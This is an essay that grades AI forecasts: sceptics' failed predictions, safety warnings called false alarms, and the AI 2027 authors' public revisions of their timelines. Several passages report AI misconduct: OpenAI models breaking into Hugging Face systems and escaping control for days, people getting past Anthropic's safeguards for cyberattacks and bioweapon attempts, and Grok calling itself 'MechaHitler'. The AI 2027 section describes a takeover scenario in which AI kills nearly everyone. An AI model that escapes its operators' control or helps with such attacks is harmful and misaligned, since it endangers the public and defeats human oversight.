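Zitron may still be right about AI companies' finances. A reader quoted by Tsai thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to earn enough to pay for everything they have committed to, and that companies may be building more data centres than are needed. Revenue growth does not settle this, because revenue is not profit. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, an expert panel for Stanford's AI100 project said in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way".

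### Gary Marcus's mixed record

Marcus has made some sceptical claims that people can check. At the start of 2025 he published 25 predictions for the year, including that AGI would not arrive and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Both were correct. Marcus deserves credit for naming a year and a number, but most forecasters would have agreed with both predictions, so these successes should raise a listener's trust in him only slightly.

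He also has an open bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Unlike most sceptical claims, the bet has a deadline and a test.

Marcus was wrong about mathematics. He called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after Schmidt made that forecast. The phrase is as overconfident as Hinton's "completely obvious". If it meant a 2% chance, Marcus would get a Brier score of 0.96.

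Marcus's easy successes and his bad miss shouldn't be averaged into one grade, because they were about different things. His claims about 2025 were mostly about AI's effect on the economy and whether it would be generally capable within months, while the miss was about how far current methods could go in one field. The miss should make people more doubtful the next time he says a particular capability is out of reach, but it should matter much less when he says companies will be slow to replace their staff.

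### Whether these misses cost anyone credibility

Zitron had a large and growing audience in the autumn of 2025. The *Wired* profile that Tsai quotes says that his newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and his podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. He told *Wired* that his attacks on AI companies had not lost his public relations firm any business. Longreads (2025) notes that his clients are mostly technology companies, some of them in AI.

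But the profile came out before Cursor was sold and before the deadline for the bubble had passed, so it is little evidence of how those failures affected Zitron's reputation. The later evidence is thinner. In a post that Tsai quotes, the blogger Nick Heer complained after Luu's audit that news outlets were still using Zitron as their AI sceptic when better-qualified ones were available. That suggests Zitron had kept his access to the media, although the audit's circulation among other writers also does his reputation some small harm.

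The AI researchers who said 2054 probably suffered no reputational damage, because the survey published a median, which can't be attributed to any one of them. The same is probably true of most LEAP panelists. Superforecasters have a reputation as a group, which Todd's ranking could damage, but there seem to be no surveys of whether their customers trust them less.

Some forecasters have corrected themselves in public. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he admits that he had doubted language models were the right tool and says he now thinks they are close to human performance. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment objects in *What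 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions settled so far favour short-range topics with plenty of data. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he may lose less credibility by changing his mind than someone whose readers came for scepticism about AI forecasting.

All this suggests that dismissive errors do little damage to reputations, but the same is true of executives' errors. The clearest difference is in which forecasts the trackers record. All five of the forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 were claims that AI would do something. The one it marked correct was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that event a 2.3% chance, but the ledger does not list their forecast as a miss. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts its entries under AGI, superintelligence,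 the singularity and jobs, and its first six, from 1958 to 1988, all expected too much.

### Three possible reasons for the difference

Sceptics may suffer less reputational damage from failed predictions because their claims often have no deadline. Journalists know when to check "AI will do this by 2025", but "AI can't do this" gives them no date. If AI later does it, the speaker can reply that the statement was true at the time. De Neufville says this about his 2025 article, and he is probably right. Hubert Dreyfus's "impossible" had no date either. Even a sceptical forecast with a date usually fails before that date, when the news is about what AI has done and not about who doubted it.

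This explains why few people keep lists of sceptics' mistakes, but it does not explain Zitron's case. He set a deadline for the bubble and a maximum price for Cursor, and was clearly wrong about both. If speakers lost their audience for missing deadlines, he should have lost some access by the autumn of 2026.

Zitron's case fits better with the idea that audiences want the message. Longreads describes the "seductive promise of some great comeuppance" for the industry. Luu thinks people cite Zitron because he shares their anger and appears to have done the calculations, which lets them say that the numbers support their view. Readers who subscribe for that reason will not cancel just because Meta's revenue went up.

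But Musk's fans also forgive his missed dates. Loyalty can protect forecasters who expected too much as well as those who expected too little, so it leads to different treatment only if one message is more popular. There is some evidence that one is. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. In the first surveys, the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of questions. People who already expect little from AI are unlikely to be shocked that someone else did. Loyalty cannot explain why the AI researchers avoided reputational damage, though, because their survey had no loyal following.

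Slow adoption could protect the reputations of both groups, because most people judge AI by what has changed around them rather than by mathematics papers. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Someone who said in 2024 that AI was overrated, meaning that it would soon stop improving, was badly wrong but may look right to a neighbour whose job has not changed in two years. Epoch AI quotes a similar remark by Dwarkesh Patel that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

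If this is the reason, sceptics should find it hardest to avoid admitting a mistake where results are public and AI competes directly with people. De Neufville's reversal fits, because AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition he follows. Revenue fits less well. It is a direct sign of adoption and grew faster than nearly everyone expected, but this seems to have done Zitron little harm, perhaps because a company's sales are as remote from most people's lives as a proof about fluids.

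Forecasts about jobs concern the near future, and they still differ widely. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% under the earlier trend. Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment runs until May 2030. If he turns out to be nearly right, many more people will have reason to question those who told them not to worry.

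## Warnings of danger that critics call false alarms

Critics often say that AI safety advocates, who warn that AI could do very serious harm, have "cried wolf". Four warnings help test this charge: OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back a language model, a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, forecasts that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections, and 2023 testimony about biological weapons. The election forecasts were mostly wrong. The OpenAI decision and the pause letter were precautions without definite predictions, and the claim about biological weapons is still unresolved.

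### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text by predicting the next word. Citing concerns about malicious use, the company withheld the trained model and released a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. The post gives no dates or probabilities for these harms and never calls the model "too dangerous". OpenAI also admitted that it was "not sure" that withholding the model was "the right decision today".

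OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But people who rated the credibility of the full model's text gave it 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so OpenAI thought releasing the full model would add little risk.

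This was a precaution, and nine months without incident did not contradict anything OpenAI had predicted. Those months are also weak evidence that the full model was safe, since most people could not use it then. The precaution may still have been pointless. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not particularly useful because others could easily reproduce the work.

Some of the feared misuse did come later, with much better models. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) summarises a report Anthropic published in September 2026 about people who had got past its safeguards and used its models for cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns, among other things.

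Critics remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as bolder than it was. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls the announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post". He points out that several of its authors, including Dario Amodei, went on to Anthropic, which held back its Claude Mythos Preview model in spring 2026 and released it with safeguards about two months later. He calls this pattern "Scare, hype, release."

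Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI, though. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had also said from the start that it planned a wider release once it had safeguards, so the release does not show that the warning was insincere.

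The GPT-2 story came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Three days later, The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026) argued that OpenAI had learned in 2019 that investors hear "dangerous" as "powerful". Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company five months after the GPT-2 announcement. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the warning attracted the investment, because Microsoft could also see what the model could do.

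This is fairly close to the story of the boy who cried wolf, since a writer used an old alarm to cast doubt on the company's account of a real break-in. Some readers went further, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who called reports of OpenAI's rogue agents "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement had got involved. But these readers were all replying on one social network, Bluesky, and there is no sign that they had trusted OpenAI before 2019.

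### The letter asking for a pause

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Most of the letter's warnings are statements about what AI can do or questions for the reader. Examples include the statement that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

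The letter contains no dated claim. Nine days later, the institute came a little closer to making one in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said it was assuming that AGI would come "sooner than many expected", then added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

No leading lab paused, and critics sometimes point out that companies went on to train much larger models without a catastrophe. This would be a good objection to someone who had predicted that the next model would cause one. But a person who asks for a precaution only has to believe that the risk is large enough to justify the precaution, and even a small risk may be enough when the possible harm is very large.

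Advocates caused some of this confusion by proposing limits that now look far too low. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society recommended outside audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although companies had already trained larger ones. This was a policy proposal, not a forecast, but someone who heard it might understandably discount the next proposal.

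The institute seems to have kept its following. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, and the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence has 134,015. The increase is poor evidence that trust in the institute grew, because more people were worried about AI by then and signing takes little effort. But the letter probably did not badly damage the institute's reputation.

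### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its annual risk report noted that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce and warned that disinformation "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". Many countries were about to vote, so the warning could soon be tested against events, although "may" does not specify how likely the outcome was.

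Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary that month, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But Meta said at the end of the year that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms around major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive, which they used to argue that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem.

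Predictions that AI fakes would swing or discredit major elections in 2024 were therefore false alarms. The evidence rules out large effects much better than small ones, because nobody can detect a fake that changes one vote in a thousand. The Forum's broader claim about disinformation was more accurate. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, but that case mainly involved networks of accounts rather than AI fakes.

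### Help with biological weapons

Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could already help with some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though not reliably. He saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" in two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026) if progress continued and people did not put safeguards in place.

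The best test of it so far comes from the beginning of that window. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. If Amodei meant that AI would let complete beginners do the laboratory work by the summer of 2025, he was wrong.

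The trial does not settle whether he was right by the summer of 2026, because models had improved much by then. It also gives little evidence about people who already have some training and might need help with only one or two steps. Companies have become more worried. OpenAI raised its risk rating in 2025, as Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts noted, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. A company can apply such a rating as a precaution, so the ratings don't prove that a novice could build a weapon.

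Amodei did not predict an attack, so the lack of one does not count against him. His claim is also hard to grade because it was conditional and companies did add safeguards. According to Millar, Anthropic's September report also covers attempts to develop bioweapons with its models. These attempts show that some people want this help, but not how much it adds to what they could do without it.

| Warning | Date or probability | What happened | Grade |
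|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Precaution |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None | No pause, and no catastrophe | Precaution |
| AI fakes in elections, 2024 | Within two years, "may" | Some fakes, but no sign of a large effect | Mostly a failed prediction |
| Biological weapons, 2023 | Two to three years, "substantial risk" | No significant help for novices in mid-2025, unclear since | Open |

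### The charge of crying wolf

The charge of false alarm usually covers much more than these four warnings. Jones says the industry has warned for years of job losses, "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and writes that "None of that has come to pass." Jones thinks this has made people suspicious, and that they may see talk of extinction as cover for everyday harms like copyright theft. Casey Mock, a writer quoted by Marcus, says the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception".

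Neither Jones nor Mock, as quoted, gives the date or wording of a failed prediction that AI would cause a catastrophe, which seems to be typical. One advocate, tired of the accusation, asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one that fully qualified, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many already agreed with the advocate.

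If advocates have made few failed predictions, they may have been careful, or they may have avoided saying anything that events could contradict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, has repeatedly refused to give a timeline. He may be right that nobody knows the date, but an audience can't learn from his record whether to trust him. The advocate who asked for examples did accept a deadline, saying in early 2025 that the charge would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

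David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge more specific in August 2025, writing that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the leading models all had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, whereas doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind.

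Sacks's objection is better than most because he names the prediction and the evidence against it. The evidence shows that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but it doesn't rule out a later one. AI 2027, the best-known story of a take-off, had placed most of it two years after that date. Sacks himself added that the race "could change".

### Comparisons with earlier panics

Some critics say that people have always expected new technology to end the world, and cite trains, electricity and the Y2K computer bug (which programmers spent years fixing before 2000). Advocates reply that most of these fears were much smaller. Hardly anyone thought trains or electricity would kill everyone. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers in the 1880s wanted electric wires buried because the wires were killing people.

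A few people feared the end of the world in 2008, when a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it might create a black hole. Physicists explained why the collider was safe, but many AI experts are themselves worried about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

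This is a good answer to the claim that AI warnings are just the usual panic, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right. AI researchers can misjudge their own field by decades, as the earlier forecasts about mathematics showed. Nuclear weapons may be the closest comparison. Experts have warned for about 80 years that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation. No such war has happened, but few people now think the warnings were silly.

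### Alexander's argument about harmless steps

Scott Alexander gives a more general reply in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

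Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make the same mistake as the patient. When California was considering SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for very large AI models, opponents pointed out that people had already worried about smaller models that turned out to be harmless. He replies that if someone warns that something may happen now and it happens later, the warning was not a failed prediction.

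The argument is sound, but it applies only when there is reason to think that danger increases at each step. Alexander gives a counterexample, a woman called Penny Panic who says before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. No rule makes this more likely each time, so people should eventually stop listening to her. As in the earlier Bayes example, they should lose trust much faster if she gives a probability of 90% each time than if she gives 2%.

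Harmless steps are some evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug is safe at any dose the patient might take, and a 50% chance that it has a fatal dose somewhere between 0 and 2,000 mg, with every value equally likely. The first 500 mg then has a 12.5% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives, the chance that the drug is safe rises from 50% to 57%. But the chance that the next 500 mg is fatal also rises, from 12.5% to 14.3%, because the fatal dose, if there is one, must now be between 500 and 2,000 mg.

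A critic who rightly becomes more relaxed about AI in general can still be wrong to relax about the next model. How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of danger. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't help hackers or terrorists in 2500, and AI can already help hackers. It is much less certain that there is some level of capability at which AI takes control from people. His argument supports testing each new model, but it includes no estimate of the likelihood of extinction.

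### Whether the warnings are advertising

Another explanation for the warnings is that they help sell AI. The Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this case, as does the Guardian article about Hugging Face. On this view, warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that it is capable enough to do a company's accounts.

Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence could destroy humanity.

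This is strong evidence that many of the people giving warnings believe them, but not that they are right. A company can also choose when to publicise a sincere belief. Alexander's strongest examples are people who left, because giving their warnings cost them money.

### Marcus on what the alarm achieved

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the warnings helped the wrong people, whether or not the speakers were sincere. He says that people who claimed AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity, which made the companies rich and powerful and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this may be part of why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic so hard to let the military use its models without the company's restrictions. Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives.

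Advocates should take Marcus's argument seriously, because a warning can be true and still have bad effects. But Marcus mainly shows that the warnings came before the money and the government's interest, not that they caused either. The companies also had products that people wanted, and customers who pay for a coding tool every month probably aren't motivated by warnings that it could be deadly.

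Marcus also relies on his view that the companies had not delivered what they promised, a view that looked stronger before AI's results in mathematics later in 2026. Even if warnings made some officials want the technology more, they may also have increased support for controlling it. Separating these effects would require evidence of what investors and officials thought before and after hearing the warnings.

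### What the public believes

Public concern about AI is high in late 2026, whereas it should be low or falling if false alarms had made the public stop believing in the danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that concern was increasing.

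Poll answers depend on the wording. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" and gave biological weapons and blackmail as examples. It is hard to say no to such a question, and 63% said yes. But Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys with different questions, and more people were negative than positive in all five.

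Most of these polls followed an alarming summer. According to Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, the Associated Press called the break-in at Hugging Face a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI for years. In September, Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for companies to slow down, with support from Musk and Altman. These events may have hidden an earlier loss of belief. However, the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

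People can also believe a warning and do little about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. If false alarms make people less willing to act without changing what they say they believe, questions about concern would not detect the effect.

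Belief in the danger doesn't seem to depend on trust in the people who warn of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in the Politico poll only 26% thought those leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. The campaign group Fight for the Future expressed both distrust and concern in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). So an executive could lose a lot of credibility without making people less afraid of AI. Trust in companies hasn't collapsed recently. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

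Polls of the public provide little evidence of what officials think, and officials have more power to act on a warning. Most voters think the Trump administration and Congress do not take AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Officials may have lost faith in the warnings, or they may care more about economic growth or competition with China. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey that asked officials and security specialists about risks such as losing control of advanced AI. The survey was the first of its kind, so there are no earlier answers to compare it with.

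Sacks is the clearest example of an official who cited a failed prediction as a reason to worry less. But according to Platformer, the administration he advised later made companies limit their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them. It seems to have taken that danger seriously, whatever Sacks thought of the doomers. His post also doesn't show that he ever believed them, so the failed prediction may not have reduced his trust in them.

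## AI 2027: revising a dated forecast in public

Sacks dismissed the kind of rapid take-off that *AI 2027* describes. Since the story came out in April 2025, its authors have moved their dates later and then earlier again, and they have graded their own predictions. Few people who make dated claims about AI have left such a full record of changing their minds. The episode is unfinished because the story's most dramatic events are set in 2027 or later.

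### The essay that made Kokotajlo's name

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" about what he expected from AI over the next five years. According to the *AI 2027* website, he foresaw that models would write out their reasoning before answering, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips.

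Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of *AI 2027* to make it more readable, went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right", and then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen.

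Kokotajlo expected two of these three developments later than they happened (the lateness ratio for the export limits is about 0.4), and his one clear false alarm was about harm. Alexander is not a neutral grader, because he was working on the sequel. Several of the successes also depended on the same assumption, that companies would keep getting better results by spending more on computing, so they are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than the same number of independent successes would be.

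The essay helped Kokotajlo's career. OpenAI hired him about a year later, and after he left in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) said the team had "an excellent track record in forecasting, especially on AI", and cited the essay as evidence.

*AI 2027* was a harder kind of forecast than its 2021 predecessor, which mostly extended existing trends. *AI 2027* also extends trends for about two years, but then AI starts to speed up AI research, which changes the trends themselves. Its website cautions that the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after that.

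### A title with one year in it

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then improve their successors, and by the end of the year AI is far better than people at every intellectual task. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe.

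Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031. Alexander admitted these later dates on launch day, in a post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, which means about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

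Lifland told AXRP that changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting. He thinks the name was one reason more people focused on the date than the team had expected. Some fixed on exactly 2027, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. Overall, he thinks the attention was good, because many people came to believe that powerful AI could arrive soon.

I would not call the title false, since a scenario has to be set in some year and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But people who never opened the launch post had only the title to go by. The authors did not add a paragraph about their longer medians to the website's introduction until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication.

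### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. The model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate when AI could replace programmers. In one version, which had about 40% of the probability, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

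That sounds like a mild assumption, but it has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI would take less than four years to become able to complete tasks of any length. The starting point makes no difference, so an AI that could manage only a billionth of a second of work in 2025 would get there on the same day. The 10% figure matters a lot, because at 5% the process would take seven and a half years. The original model used 10% in every run of this version, with no allowance for uncertainty about the figure.

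titotal also found that a graph the team had shared as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model. Lifland had meant it to give only a rough idea. He compared it with real runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative. To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fitted it. They put superhuman programmers anywhere from less than a year away to never.

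Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors, and the project paid titotal $500 and promised corrections. Lifland defended the idea behind the curve by arguing that the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than the step from one day to ten. He and Kokotajlo also held to their main conclusion that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not change their medians much, then edited this to say that it might. By July, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

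In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality, and joked that the way to get one is to post the wrong answer at length. He has a point, because the team's published code and assumptions let an outsider find the mistakes. Musk's "next year" prediction could not have been checked in this way.

titotal did not object to rough models as such, but did object to people treating them as rigorous research and, most of all, to people basing life decisions on them. Lifland thinks the critique was too dismissive of the whole exercise, and some people would go further than titotal and publish no dates at all.

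### "Officially been postponed"

By August 2025 Kokotajlo had publicly pushed back his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029. Hardly anyone outside the field seems to have noticed. In November he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his usual AGI forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

This time people noticed the change, and Marcus announced it as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He noted that Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, and he argued that American policy now rested on a fantasy. According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods".

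Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years since publication, from 2028 to 2030. To someone who remembered only the title, AI 2027, it looked like a three-year shift and a broken promise, although 2027 had not yet begun.

Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. A median forecast of around 2030 just about supports that claim, but it also leaves nearly an even chance that AGI arrives by then. Marcus then predicted, without giving a probability, that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029.

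### The clarification of January 2026

On December 31, 2025, the team released a new forecasting model with later dates. Newspapers reported the delay, often inaccurately. Inc. ran a headline saying that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, but even in AI 2027's darker ending this happens in 2030.

In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project said journalists had wrongly implied that the team was confident in 2027 and had mixed up three dates: the most likely year, the median, and the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. That last date can be quite different from the median of many simulated runs. The model's website also loaded Lifland's settings by default, which are slower than Kokotajlo's, and several papers reported the results as Kokotajlo's view. The page labeled the settings as Lifland's, but the team changed the default anyway.

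The most useful part of the clarification is a dated list of both men's past medians for AGI, mostly with links to where they had stated them. (The team uses "AGI" for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.) Kokotajlo's goes back to 2018, when his forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070. It had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. With the later updates added, the record since *AI 2027* looks like this:

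| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the team gave a range instead. Its members put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

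### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

The method compares actual progress on a measure with the progress AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so on a simple calculation progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted. The revenue prediction was closer, at $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

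They estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and used that figure to work out new dates. The story's take-off starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts about a year. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32, so the take-off would start around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this they got a take-off from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

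The multiplier can mislead because it depends on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and these were mostly on pace. Suppose all seven scored 1, and the other eight fell into four categories and all scored 0.5. The average over predictions would be 0.73, but the average over the five categories would be 0.6. In the actual grading, averaging over predictions gave 75%, while averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. The forecasters chose the category average, arguing that spending on computers is a weaker indicator of AI progress than AI's abilities are. The argument is sensible, and the choice made their own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust it.

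The graph that titotal criticised also made the forecast harder to grade. METR's time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team had published, but at 1.04 times the pace the model should have shown. A strict grader would use 0.66, because the public saw the published graph.

The authors also went through the story almost line by line. They admitted that one prediction had already been true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but put the real gap at two months at most. They had also forecast that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors called this a potential counterexample but were unsure whether to count it, because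 users had prompted some of the behaviour. An outside grader might have marked the forecast wrong.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team regraded the story in August and put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase from the earlier figure of 65% doesn't show that progress had sped up, because the team had changed the set of predictions. It had dropped the test scores for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and some older predictions about computing power. The update also reports new misses. For example, the team saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI companies' research, which the story describes in its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up".

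### The dates move closer again

By then the team had already reversed direction and shortened its timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI is an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

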